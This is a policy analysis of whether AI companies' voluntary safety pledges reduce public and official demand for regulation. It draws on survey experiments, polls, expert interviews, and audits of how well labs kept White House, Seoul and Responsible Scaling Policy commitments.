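Officials reacted much like the public. Malhotra and colleagues surveyed 923 of them in 2015, including mayors, council members, legislators and their staff. Support for regulation fell by 11 to 12 points when a whole industry took large voluntary steps, and by 7 to 10 points when it took small ones. The size of each drop varied with whether the issue came first, second or third in the survey. Support hardly changed when only half the companies took part.

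The next year the researchers asked another 608 officials about programs with five different levels of participation. These are the results when the analysis includes only each official's reaction to the first program they read about on each issue:

| Share of companies that join | Change in support for regulation |
|---|---|
| 50% | −4 |
| 55% | −2 |
| 75% | −4 |
| 95% | −8 |
| 100% | −14 |

The program's effect was more than 40% smaller when 95% of companies joined than when all of them did. A likely reason is that a law still has an obvious use while some companies hold out, since it would make them do what the others already do. Once the whole industry has joined, supporters of a law have to argue that the program itself is too weak.

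Applying these numbers to Congress would be risky. Only 9% of the officials emailed in 2015 and 6% of those emailed in 2016 completed the survey. At least three-quarters of the respondents were local officials, and fewer than 40 of the 2016 respondents worked at the federal level.

An experiment with state legislators points in the same direction. *How Private Politics Alters Legislative Responsiveness* (Druckman and Valdes, 2019) tested messages from constituents that mentioned private politics, in which activists press companies directly instead of going through government. These messages made legislators of both parties less likely to engage with the constituent, and made Republicans in particular less likely to say they would act or change their position. Druckman and Valdes suggest that legislators expect less credit for change achieved this way and may feel less necessary. If so, AI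 campaigners who tell a legislator that they are also negotiating with the labs may weaken their own request, even if the labs have promised nothing.

### Was the effect an artifact?

The survey's design explains part of the difference between broad and narrow programs. Someone who has just read that every company will act may find a promise by half of them disappointing. To remove that comparison, Malhotra and colleagues also analyzed only the answers about the first program each person read about on the first issue. In those answers, support among Audubon affiliates fell by 17 to 19 points for a broad program and 6 to 8 for a narrow one. In the first group of officials, it fell by 9 points for a broad program and 4 for a narrow one. Broad programs still had a larger effect, but narrow programs reduced support more than they did on average across all the answers.

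People might also have changed their answers because the survey asked them the same question twice. To check this, the researchers ran two more experiments, on insecticides and tuna, with about 4,000 American adults in March 2018, and randomly left out the initial question for some participants. The programs reduced support by about the same amount either way.

Kim, Macey and Underhill later had much more trouble finding the effect. Their paper, *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (2023), used real pledges by well-known companies in two experiments with more than 2,800 Americans. (ESG stands for environmental, social and governance, a label for corporate responsibility.) Hajin Kim had been a research assistant on the earlier work.

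The first experiment tested whether learning about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste changed people's support for laws that put a refundable deposit on bottles. The pledges improved people's view of Coca-Cola's morality and credibility but had no significant effect on support for the laws. They also did not make people more likely to follow the company's lead when it backed or opposed such a law. If the same is true of AI, a good reputation for safety would not make it easier for a lab to turn the public against a bill.

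In the second experiment, the team tried to make opinions as easy to change as possible. They chose insecticides, an obscure issue on which Malhotra and colleagues had found their largest effect, and described Walmart's efforts with an endorsement from the environmental group Friends of the Earth. Support for regulation rose by about 3 points out of 100. Participants who read about Walmart's efforts were more likely to think the problem was already being fixed, a belief associated with less support for regulation. They also thought Walmart was less likely to oppose the rules, which was associated with more support. These two effects largely offset each other.

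Kim and colleagues also repeated the test of an industry-wide program. They found no effect in the full sample and a fall of less than 2 points among participants who passed a check on whether they had taken in the information.

That makes a ten-point fall among the general public look doubtful, or at least heavily dependent on how a survey presents the program. It is weaker evidence about activists and officials, because Kim and colleagues studied only members of the public. They acknowledge that their experiments cannot show whether voluntary efforts give a company more credibility with regulators or persuade campaigners to target companies instead of seeking laws, the two effects that most worry people suspicious of AI labs.

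### When a company's example raises support for a law

Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, found that announced changes in corporate practice could increase support for legislation. Their two competing hypotheses were that people would decide the private sector was handling the problem, and that the announcement would make them notice a problem that needed regulating. In their two studies, the effect varied with people's politics. Kim and colleagues describe a similar earlier finding that commitments by individual companies moderately increased support for regulation, particularly among conservatives. People who normally distrust regulation may be reassured to see a business adopt the practice first.

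The results are easier to reconcile given which laws each team asked about. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would make everyone do what a company had already chosen to do. An example from an American Bar Foundation project on the same question is whether McDonald's giving up eggs from caged hens would make its customers favor a ban on cages. If McDonald's can manage without caged hens, such a ban looks practical. Malhotra and colleagues mostly asked about rules that went far beyond the voluntary program. A fishing fleet that stays out of 20% of the tuna's waters gives people a reason to think a total ban is unnecessary, without showing that one would be practical.

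The number of companies that act also matters. One company acting alone shows that the practice is possible but leaves most of the problem unsolved, while action by a whole industry leaves less for a law to do.

A pledge could raise support for a law that copies it while lowering support for a stricter one. The labs' safety frameworks may have made it easier to support SB 53, which made such frameworks compulsory. The same frameworks might make a moratorium, or a license that a regulator could refuse, seem excessive. Both effects would suit a lab that wanted to avoid strict regulation. Pollsters who asked only whether people want AI regulated would miss these effects, because the same number of people could say yes while having a weaker law in mind.

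The effect of a pledge also depends on whether people believe it. *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (2021) reports an experiment with 1,564 people in Switzerland, which held a national referendum on how to regulate what companies do in other countries. About 60% of participants initially supported state intervention. Corporate self-regulation reduced that support, but only credible initiatives reduced it substantially.

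### Two experiments on AI

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read good news about AI's effect on the environment (that it could reduce energy use in buildings), bad news (that its own electricity use could rival that of entire countries), or nothing. Participants then rated their support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies on a scale from −100 to 100. Those who had read nothing averaged about 42.

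Good news lowered support for regulation by 4.2 points, which was not statistically significant at the 5% level. The drop was 6.0 points, and significant, when the text attributed the information to a news article rather than a scientific study. Bad news raised support by 5.4 points. Since the scale has 200 points, the overall effect of good news is equivalent to about 2 points on the scale that Malhotra and colleagues used. Good news also raised optimism about AI and the environment by about 20 points, much more than it changed views on regulation.

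This only weakly supports the idea that reassurance about AI reduces demand for regulation. The texts came from scientists or journalists and described what the technology could do, not what a company had promised. A reader could accept that AI will make office buildings more efficient and still want rules for data centers.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, come closer to testing the choice between pledges and laws. In December 2025 they showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of imaginary proposals for governing AI in workplaces, policing and warfare. Each proposal randomly combined three features: whether it put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology companies had authority, and whether it was national or international. This method, a conjoint experiment, measures how much each feature affects people's choices.

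Participants preferred safety to innovation by 12 percentage points, and government to company authority by only about 3. If the two preferences are additive, a proposal in which companies regulate themselves and put safety first would be more popular than one in which a government puts innovation first. Many people may therefore care more about whether safety comes first than about who is in charge. Companies could use pledges to exploit that, especially where government policy openly favors speed.

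Participants in the United States, Britain, Germany and China preferred government authority, those in India and South Africa had no clear preference, and Brazilians leaned slightly toward the companies. For AI in the workplace, participants overall had no clear preference. But Lundgren and Tallberg did not test whether people change their minds after a company makes a promise. Their participants also knew nothing about the companies in the proposals, so they could not take into account whether those companies had broken earlier promises.

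### What carries over to safety pledges

The finding about breadth is the most useful for judging AI pledges. If it carries over, Anthropic's decision to delay training a model should do little to reduce demand for a law, because its rivals made no such promise. An agreement among all the leading labs would reduce that demand more. The White House accord is closer to that, but it includes no Chinese developer, and officials in the second survey found even a program that 95% of companies had joined much less persuasive than a complete one. But most people may not know who is missing from the accord, so a ceremony with the best-known companies could make it look complete to them.

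Advocates who want to keep up pressure for a law therefore have a reason to publicize which labs haven't made a pledge. They also face an awkward choice about whether to push for a promise from every lab, which would weaken their case for a law the most but could reduce risk more than a promise from one lab.

The environmental experiments probably overstate how reassuring an AI pledge would be. They told participants to suppose that companies would take the steps described, whereas the public can't be sure that AI companies will keep their pledges. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) used 30 indicators to judge how well each of 16 companies had kept one set of promises, a task that few voters will attempt. Many Americans also doubt the companies' motives. In a survey reported in Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 43% thought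 the regulations proposed by the industry were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public.

Distrust may also affect whether people see a pledge as a step toward a law or a substitute for one. Kolcava and Bernauer (2021), in *Greening the Economy through Voluntary Private Sector Initiatives or Government Regulation?*, surveyed 1,677 Swiss adults. Those who thought companies and the state generally cooperate were more supportive of self-regulation. Those who thought one obstructs the other tended to want either self-regulation or government rules. People who believed companies go green only under pressure were more likely to see companies as obstructing the government. The survey was not an experiment, so it cannot show which belief came first. But it suggests that someone who thinks AI labs act only under pressure would see a pledge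 as an attempt to avoid a law, and might want the law more.

AI campaigners will probably also be harder to satisfy than Audubon members. If fishing companies avoid 40% of the tuna's waters, people can estimate how much of the problem remains, but nobody can say with much confidence how far a lab's safeguards reduce the chance of a catastrophe. Someone who fears extinction may also find even a small remaining chance unacceptable.

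### The experiment nobody has run

No published experiment appears to have shown people an actual AI safety pledge and measured how it changed their support for a law. Such an experiment would not be hard to design, but these pledges, unusually, often come with warnings about the technology itself, and the design would have to account for that. When a lab's leader says that AI could be catastrophic and promises to be careful, the warning may increase demand for a law while the promise reduces it. An experiment that showed people the whole statement could find no effect even if the warning and the promise each had a large one.

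Researchers could separate them by randomly giving participants one of these texts:

| Text | What comparing it with the others would reveal |
|---|---|
| Neutral facts about AI companies | How much regulation people want without a pledge |
| A lab leader's warning about AI | Whether the warning alone raises demand |
| One lab's pledge, without the warning | Whether the promise alone lowers demand |
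| The same pledge with the warning | Whether the two cancel out |
| The same pledge, made by every leading lab | Whether breadth matters as much as it did for tuna |
| One lab's pledge, with its record of kept and broken promises | Whether the effect survives when people know the record |

All participants would then rate several laws, from one that makes the pledge compulsory to one that bans training more capable models. They could also choose whether to sign a petition or give part of their payment to a campaign, since people can change a stated opinion without giving anything up. Detecting an effect as small as the one Kim and colleagues found for Walmart would require large groups. If answers varied as much as they did in that study, each comparison would need about 770 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference.

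The most important participants would be members of AI campaign groups and the staff of legislators working on AI bills, whom an ordinary online survey would miss. There may be too few of them to split into six groups, so the researchers might test only the neutral text and the pledge by every lab on them. The researchers should also survey all participants again a few months later, because a week-long drop in support for regulation matters little unless a legislature votes that week, while a lasting drop could cause a campaign to lose volunteers.

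If support for the strict laws fell while support for the mild one held steady or rose, that would be direct evidence for the suspicion that pledges forestall regulation. If legislative staff changed their views but the public did not, campaigners would have reason to worry less about the labs' public statements and more about what they say in legislators' offices.

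## What the public and policy experts think of the companies' motives

Surveys suggest that few Americans trust the companies that make AI safety pledges. In June 2026, the polling firm Verasight asked 1,690 American adults about the regulations that AI companies have proposed for their own industry. It found that 43% thought the proposals mainly benefit the companies, 9% thought the companies were genuinely trying to protect the public, 15% saw both motives equally, and 33% said they didn't know enough to judge. Among people with an opinion, nearly two-thirds thought the companies were mainly serving themselves.

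The answer that 43% chose described regulatory capture, meaning self-interested efforts to shape regulation in favor of established companies. Verasight offered no answer for people who suspect the companies of trying to prevent a law altogether, so its survey can't show how many Americans share that suspicion.

Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports a survey taken during a public dispute between Anthropic and the US government over the safety of a new model. In it, 30% trusted the government more to judge the model's safety, 14% trusted Anthropic more, and 56% weren't familiar enough with the dispute to have an opinion. Republicans favored the government by 38% to 9%, which may reflect their loyalty to the Trump administration as much as their views of AI companies. A more general question avoids some of that problem. Asked who should have the final say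 when a government and an AI company disagree about safety, 49% chose the government and 16% the company, and Democrats and Republicans chose the government at almost the same rate.

### Required or voluntary review

The AI Policy Institute, a think tank, asked more directly about the choice between pledges and laws. Its report *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes a survey of 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, 2026. Respondents preferred required government review of the most advanced models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. Voters aged 18 to 34 were less sure, and only half of them chose required review.

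The AI Policy Institute, in *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation*, describes its purpose as advocating oversight to reduce potentially catastrophic risks from AI. It publishes its full questionnaire in *AI Toplines* (2026), and many of the questions give arguments for both sides. But just before choosing between required and voluntary review, participants read two questions about government safety checks, one of which mentioned cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks. Thinking about these threats may have made participants less willing to leave testing to the companies' discretion.

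*AI* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Mintz, describes a June 2 executive order in which Trump set up a voluntary system for the government to review advanced models before release. Eight days later, Republicans in the institute's survey preferred required review by 62% to 24%. The question didn't mention that Trump had chosen the voluntary option, and mentioning it might have changed some of their minds.

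Another advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, found much the same among Republican voters in May. In its poll, 71% wanted the law to require independent security testing, 17% preferred voluntary testing by the companies, and 12% wanted no testing standards (ARI, 2026). Verasight, which is not an advocacy group, found even more support for binding rules. In its survey, 89% of adults supported making companies disclose their safety-test results, and 80% supported letting the federal government block a risky system. Verasight offered four levels of support or opposition for each rule but presented no argument against it, so these figures are probably higher than they would be after a real debate.

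The AI Policy Institute's results also suggest what would satisfy voters who want strict limits. Its survey described a temporary ban on building systems more powerful than today's, and set it against two different alternatives:

| Alternative to the ban | Chose the ban | Chose the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| No regulation of AI systems | 63% | 17% |
| Mandatory safety and security measures | 21% | 66% |

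Most people who chose a ban over no regulation apparently wanted some kind of rule more than a ban in particular. A lab that feared a ban could therefore gain a lot from a milder law. The survey did not ask people to choose between a ban and voluntary safeguards, so it is unclear how much of that gain a lab could get from a pledge alone.

### Has demand for a law fallen since 2023?

If pledges had lulled the public, demand for regulation should have weakened as the pledges multiplied. The AI Policy Institute's first poll is a convenient baseline because YouGov conducted it in July 2023, the month seven companies gave their commitments to the Biden administration. Axios' *Exclusive poll* reported in August that 82% of the 1,001 voters did not trust technology executives to regulate AI. The progressive advocacy group Demand Progress surveyed 2,257 likely voters for its *National AI Toplines*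 in November 2025, before the institute's 2026 survey.

| Date | Choice offered | For the government's role | For the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Support or oppose a federal agency to regulate AI | 56% | 14% |
| November 2025 | Required minimum safety standards, or developers decide for themselves whether models are safe | 86% | 7% |
| June 2026 | Required or voluntary government review | 65% | 22% |
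| June 2026 | Government-led or company-led standards | 62% | 24% |
| June 2026 | Mandatory safety measures or no regulation | 78% | 8% |

Differences of 20 points between polls with different questions tell us little about change over time. In June 2026 alone, support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight versions of the question asked on the same two days. The fall from 86% in November to 65% in June is weak evidence that pledges worked, because the alternative in November was to let developers judge their own models, while in June it was to let the government test models if the company agreed, which is easier to accept. The difference between the 56% who supported an agency in 2023 and the 78% who chose mandatory measures in 2026 is no better as evidence that pledges failed, because a person can want safety rules without wanting a new agency to write them.

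The AI Policy Institute asked one similar question in both years, about whether people were more excited or more concerned about AI. Concern fell from 62% to 56%, while excitement fell from 21% to 18%. People could be slightly less worried, but the change could also come from the use of different online panels, and it is close to what chance could produce in samples of this size. Even if people are less worried, they don't necessarily want less regulation.

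The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides a better comparison because mostly the same people answered the same question twice. In February and March 2026, 65% of about 1,330 adults thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In June and July, 68% did. The change was not statistically significant, but the margin of error makes a fall of more than about 2 points unlikely. The survey could detect changes in opinion over those four months, since opposition to new data centers in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61%.

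So the executive order on voluntary review and OpenAI's call for federal regulation, both in early June, did not noticeably satisfy people who wanted the government to do more. But the second round of the survey ended in July, before the White House accord and Amodei's call to slow down. Without the pledges, demand for government action might also have risen faster as AI became more capable and more people used it.

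Americans support regulating AI more than they support regulating business in general. In the Demand Progress poll, 68% worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much, and 21% worried more about the opposite. On business in general, they split evenly, 44% to 45%. Among Republicans, 62% worried more about too little regulation of AI, although 61% worried more about too much regulation of business. Only 12% of all respondents trusted AI companies to give safety adequate priority, and 70% distrusted them.

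### Who should make the rules, and for what purpose

People who distrust companies might still let them write the rules if the rules put safety first. The seven-country experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg is useful here because its conjoint design forced people to choose between things that they might otherwise have demanded together. A participant might see these two proposals for AI in policing:

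| | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Strengthen people's safety against AI harms | Strengthen technological innovation in AI |
| Who develops the regulation | Technology firms | Government authorities |
| Level | National | National |

Someone who wants both safety and government control must give up one of them. Each participant chose one proposal from each of nine pairs. Mixing the features at random cancels out the effect of some careless answers. For example, participants chose the proposal listed first 56% of the time, but each feature was equally likely to appear in either proposal.

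When the two proposals differed in purpose, the one for safety won about 61% of the time, but when they differed in authority, the one from the government won only about 52% or 53% of the time. The average advantages of about 12 points for safety and 3 for government authority also include pairs in which both proposals had the same purpose or the same authority.

The results for the United States imply these chances for proposals at the national level:

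| Who develops the regulation | Purpose | Chance that Americans choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Safety | 60% |
| Technology firms | Safety | 57% |
| Government | Innovation | 43% |
| Technology firms | Innovation | 40% |

In the conjoint experiment, respondents supported a safety plan from the companies only slightly less than one from the government. This seems to conflict with the AI Policy Institute's finding that voters preferred government-led standards by 62% to 24%. Part of the explanation may be that the institute's company-led option also let firms judge whether they were meeting their own standards. The conjoint proposals mentioned only who would develop the regulation, although an introduction had described the companies' version as self-regulation. Americans may object less to companies writing safety rules than to companies judging their own compliance. If so, a pledge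 that includes independent auditors, as the White House accord does, would answer the stronger objection.

Careless answers probably also weakened the measured preferences. About 39% of participants failed a demanding attention check, and the preferences were slightly stronger among those who passed. The preference for government was 3 to 4 points stronger in the second and third topics people considered than in the first, where it must have been close to zero. People seem to have started with little opinion about who should be in charge and formed one as they went along.

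The pattern varied a good deal between countries:

| Country | Advantage of safety over innovation | Advantage of government over technology firms |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22 points | 5 points |
| Germany | 21 | 6 |
| United States | 17 | 3 |
| South Africa | 14 | −3 (not significant) |
| Brazil | 9 | −3 |
| India | 3 (not significant) | 2 (not significant) |
| China | 1 (not significant) | 10 |

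For participants in China, who makes the rules mattered more than what the rules are for. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in Brazil and South Africa are more open to private authority because their governments are less equipped to regulate complex technology. Participants generally trusted technology companies more than their governments, especially in India and South Africa. A pledge might therefore replace a law more easily in those countries than in the United States or Europe, although the labs have aimed most of their pledges at Western governments.

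### What policy experts said in private

AI policy experts see things that the public doesn't, such as how companies behave in meetings with legislators. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) conducted 17 anonymous interviews in January and February 2024 about how industry influences American AI policy. They spoke to one current and one former congressional staffer, five academics or researchers, and people at advocacy groups, think tanks and a foundation. Four of the interviewees were based in the European Union or Britain. The researchers found interviewees through lists of experts, relevant institutions, internet searches and referrals from people they knew, and did not contact anyone who then worked for a company developing general-purpose AI.

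The interviewer showed each expert a list of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy. Wei and colleagues report six that came up often:

| Channel | Interviews | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies draw attention to some problems and solutions and away from others |
| Advocacy | 13 | They lobby, meet officials and host dinners and briefings |
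| Academic capture | 10 | They fund research and promote researchers who share their views |
| Information management | 9 | They withhold information or release only what helps them |
| Status | 7 | Officials defer to technical experts and want to be close to famous executives |
| Media capture | 7 | They sponsor articles and host events with news organizations |

Interviewees worried that safety pledges such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the voluntary commitments to the White House were setting the agenda for regulation, and that companies were using them to show officials that developers were already being thoughtful. On this account, a pledge influences a law by defining what a reasonable law would contain, even if no one stops calling for one. Wei and colleagues add that such influence isn't always harmful and that self-regulation can often help.

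The experts disagreed about why companies sometimes call for regulation. One thought some companies truly accepted that public health and safety should be a priority. Another thought companies with selfish aims could co-opt the positions of those that sincerely wanted rules. The former congressional staffer suspected that large companies wanted to write their existing practices into law, which would cost them little and force competitors to catch up.

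That last suspicion is close to the answer that 43% of the public chose in the Verasight survey, but most of the experts worried instead that industry influence would produce weak regulation or none. Only three discussed the use of regulation to hurt competitors, and two of them thought it didn't apply. One argued that barriers to entry hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars. The other said that AI developers weren't seeking such barriers because their products were not yet a commercial success. That reason is weaker now that investors value Anthropic so highly.

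The counts show which channels these experts considered important. Wei and colleagues did not choose the experts at random, so 15 interviews out of 17 doesn't mean that 88% of AI policy experts agree. Showing people a list may also have prompted answers they would not have given unaided. Wei and colleagues interviewed no company employees, which removed one source of bias but also excluded the people best placed to say what the companies intended. An expert who watches a company lobby against a bill may not know whether the lobbying changed anyone's vote.

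Interviews are better at revealing how influence works when it leaves no public record. The experts described dinners that stretched the limits on gifts to officials, and legislators who felt they had to meet lobbyists to avoid seeming rude. Most did not think industry had already captured American AI policy, but many worried about how much influence it had. No general-purpose AI rules were yet being enforced in the United States at the time, so the experts were mostly judging the earliest stage of the contest over regulation.

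### Who is easier to reassure

Safety pledges cannot easily make a distrustful public complacent, but they may work better on officials and campaigners. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025), which used a nationally representative American survey from 2023, found that people who trusted AI companies more were less inclined to support restrictions such as slowing AI development or banning some advanced systems. If trust causes the lower support, a pledge could reduce demand for a law by making people trust the company. Yet after more than two years of pledges, just 12% of voters in the Demand Progress poll trusted the companies on safety. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for regulation, but they asked only whether AI requires regulation, and someone who trusts the companies could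 easily agree with that.

The public may be more inattentive than gullible. Fewer than a quarter of Lundgren and Tallberg's participants correctly answered all three simple questions about AI, one of which was to pick Anthropic out of a list of companies. People who have never heard of Anthropic can't be reassured by its safety framework, but they also won't notice if a legislature drops a bill because of that framework. Distrust restrains officials only if voters act on it, whether in elections such as those of November 2026 or between them. In the Demand Progress poll, 46% said they would be less likely to vote for a member of Congress who supported blocking state AI laws, but 30% said more likely.

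Officials pay much closer attention to what the labs promise, and they get much of their information from the same companies. Industry organizations hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that policymakers who recognize their own ignorance ask dominant technology companies, which have an interest in the answer. It also warns that hasty laws can lead to capture, so it does not conclude that officials should regulate faster. In the experiments on environmental rules, officials also wanted less regulation after reading about voluntary programs.

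Some evidence suggests that officials might resist letting companies make the rules. Lundgren and Tallberg compared participants who had high incomes, high education and professional or managerial jobs with those who had none of these. The first group, which is more like the people who hold office, had a stronger preference for government authority, by about 9 points, but its preference for putting safety ahead of innovation was weaker by about the same amount. Such people might insist that the government make the rules and then accept weak ones.

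Campaigners distrust the companies more openly, but some depend on them for money, data or work. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees recalled asking a circle of researchers at a conference on fairness in AI, all very critical of corporate influence, how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, and a large share had. Another expert explained that companies need not pay people to change their minds, because they can support those who already hold convenient views. A lab could weaken a campaign in the same way, by giving money and attention to the advocates who already prefer voluntary measures.

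## Whether the companies have kept their safety pledges

Anyone who settles for voluntary measures relies on the companies to keep their promises. Since 2023, companies have kept many of the promises that required little of them, but the leading labs have weakened the most demanding one, which was to stop if they could not make a model safe.

### Turning a promise into a score

The commitments companies made to the Biden White House filled three pages and did not specify what would count as keeping them. For example, one was a general promise to protect children, which could mean reporting abusive images, keeping young children off a chatbot or many other things. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September and Apple in July 2024. They said they intended to honor the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

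Jennifer Wang and three colleagues audited all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They worked in four steps:

1. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the wording of the commitments themselves.
2. They collected what each company had published about its own conduct up to the end of 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports.
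3. Two of them separately answered every question for every company, 480 answers in all. They agreed on 363, or about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.
4. They gave a point if the documents showed that the company had done what the question asked, and no point if the documents fell short or did not exist. A company also got the point if a question did not apply to it.

The average score was 52%, according to the published version. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which had signed last, scored 13%. The averages for each commitment varied even more:

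| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images so that people can identify them | 92% |
| Report publicly on what models can do, their limits and their risks | 64% |
| Research risks to society and protect privacy and children | 55% |
| Share information about dangers with other companies and governments | 53% |
| Have people attack models to find dangers before release (red-teaming) | 35% |
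| Apply AI to society's greatest challenges and educate the public | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights from theft | 17% |

Companies did best on promises that suited their business. All 16 described what their models could do, which also helps to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, and no company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI.

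The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined that September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices were already closer to the commitments. If so, a high score may show that a company promised what it was doing anyway. The audit could not establish what any company would have done without the pledge.

### Protecting model weights

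Model weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model. A thief who copies them can run the model without the company's safeguards, so this commitment matters for most of the catastrophic risks that the labs warn about. The auditors turned it into three questions, and by their count only five companies earned any points:

| Has the company shown that it... | Amazon | Anthropic | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI |
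|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stores and works with weights securely? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| has a program to detect threats from insiders? | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| limits access to staff who need it? | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Score** | 33% | 67% | 33% | 67% | 67% |

Anthropic earned its first point by describing controls such as requiring two people to approve certain actions. It earned the second because its Responsible Scaling Policy mentioned an insider risk program. It missed the third because the policy discussed tools for managing access but did not specifically apply them to model weights. The auditors scored only what they could read, so Anthropic's staff may well have restricted access to the weights without the company getting credit for it.

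The other 11 companies scored zero. They may still have protected their weights, and some of them mostly don't develop models. Companies also have a good reason to keep details of their security from thieves. Still, at least one company publicly met each requirement, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

Small decisions can change such a score a lot. Wang and colleagues list Palantir among the 11 companies that scored zero, but their grid of individual answers gives it all three points. Counting those points would raise the average from 17% to 23%. Anthropic made no models that generate audio or images, so it got four points by default for marking such content. Without those four questions, its overall score would be 77% instead of 80%.

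The auditors also gave credit for a constructive step even if the company undermined it in other ways. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. When scores are based on disclosure, a careless company that publishes a lot can therefore score higher than a careful one that publishes little.

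Even if a company scored perfectly, much of what people expect from oversight would be missing. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses a three-part definition of accountability: outsiders can observe what a company does, a competent body can make it justify its conduct, and that body can impose consequences. US medical device regulators can do all three, including taking a device off the market. The audit of the White House commitments covers only the first part, and the government had not set up a body to do the rest.

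### The AI Safety Index

A broader assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The nonprofit institute collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, using public documents and a survey that five of them completed. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, guided by 37 indicators. Each expert decided how much weight to give the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades. These are the overall results, along with the grades in two of the six areas:

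| Company | Overall | Overall in winter 2025 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D | F | F |
| Mistral | F | Not graded | F | F |

Unlike the White House audit, the index compares companies with what the experts consider good practice, whether or not a company promised it. DeepSeek's F is therefore not evidence of a broken pledge. The experts' more relevant finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Some had made pausing depend on what their competitors did.

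The institute also launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in early 2026, and it intends the index to put reputational pressure on companies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that several of the graders share the institute's worries about advanced AI. Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes companies that let customers download their models and add their own safeguards. The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the experts disagreed.

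An organization that wants binding laws has a reason to stress the failures of voluntary promises, and a different panel might have given Anthropic a B instead of a C+. But anyone can check whether a company has weakened a written promise by comparing the old text with the new.

### OpenAI's 20% and the promises made in Seoul

In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Both of its leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team, saying it was spreading the work across its other research groups. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had struggled to get enough computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to 20%.

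The promise could be read in at least two ways. If OpenAI's chips in July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year, the team might have expected 20 units every year, or 20 units in total over four years, which is five a year. OpenAI had also tied the promise to the computing power it had at the time. If its capacity later grew to 1,000 units a year, even 20 units a year would be only 2% of the total. Only OpenAI knew how it divided its chips, so outsiders had to rely on former employees.

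This case also shows a gap in the White House audit. At the end of 2024, seven months after OpenAI disbanded the team, the auditors gave the company their highest score, including the point for advancing AI safety research. The point was fair under their rules because OpenAI was still doing such research.

Sixteen companies made a more demanding set of promises at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. They included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai. The companies agreed to publish safety frameworks that set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

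Some signers did not keep even the promise to publish a framework. More than two years later, the Future of Life Institute found that Z.ai had not published one and urged Mistral to publish a full one. xAI had a framework, but the experts found no procedure linking a breached threshold to a decision about release. The four companies that weakened their promises to pause had also signed in Seoul. The Seoul promise did not depend on what competitors did, so it is hard to reconcile with a policy of pausing only if competitors are careful too. The companies could argue, however, that no model had yet required them to choose between stopping and breaking their word.

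### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-documented case, because the company publishes each version and explains the changes. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. The company originally had to pause if it could not meet the level a model required in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research institute GovAI.

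The wording changed as follows:

| Date | What Anthropic wrote about pausing |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | The system requires it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress "outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures" |
| October 2024 | It is maintaining "our commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards" |
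| February 2026 | It recommends safeguards for the whole industry, but "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
| April 2026 | It remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, even if the policy does not require it |

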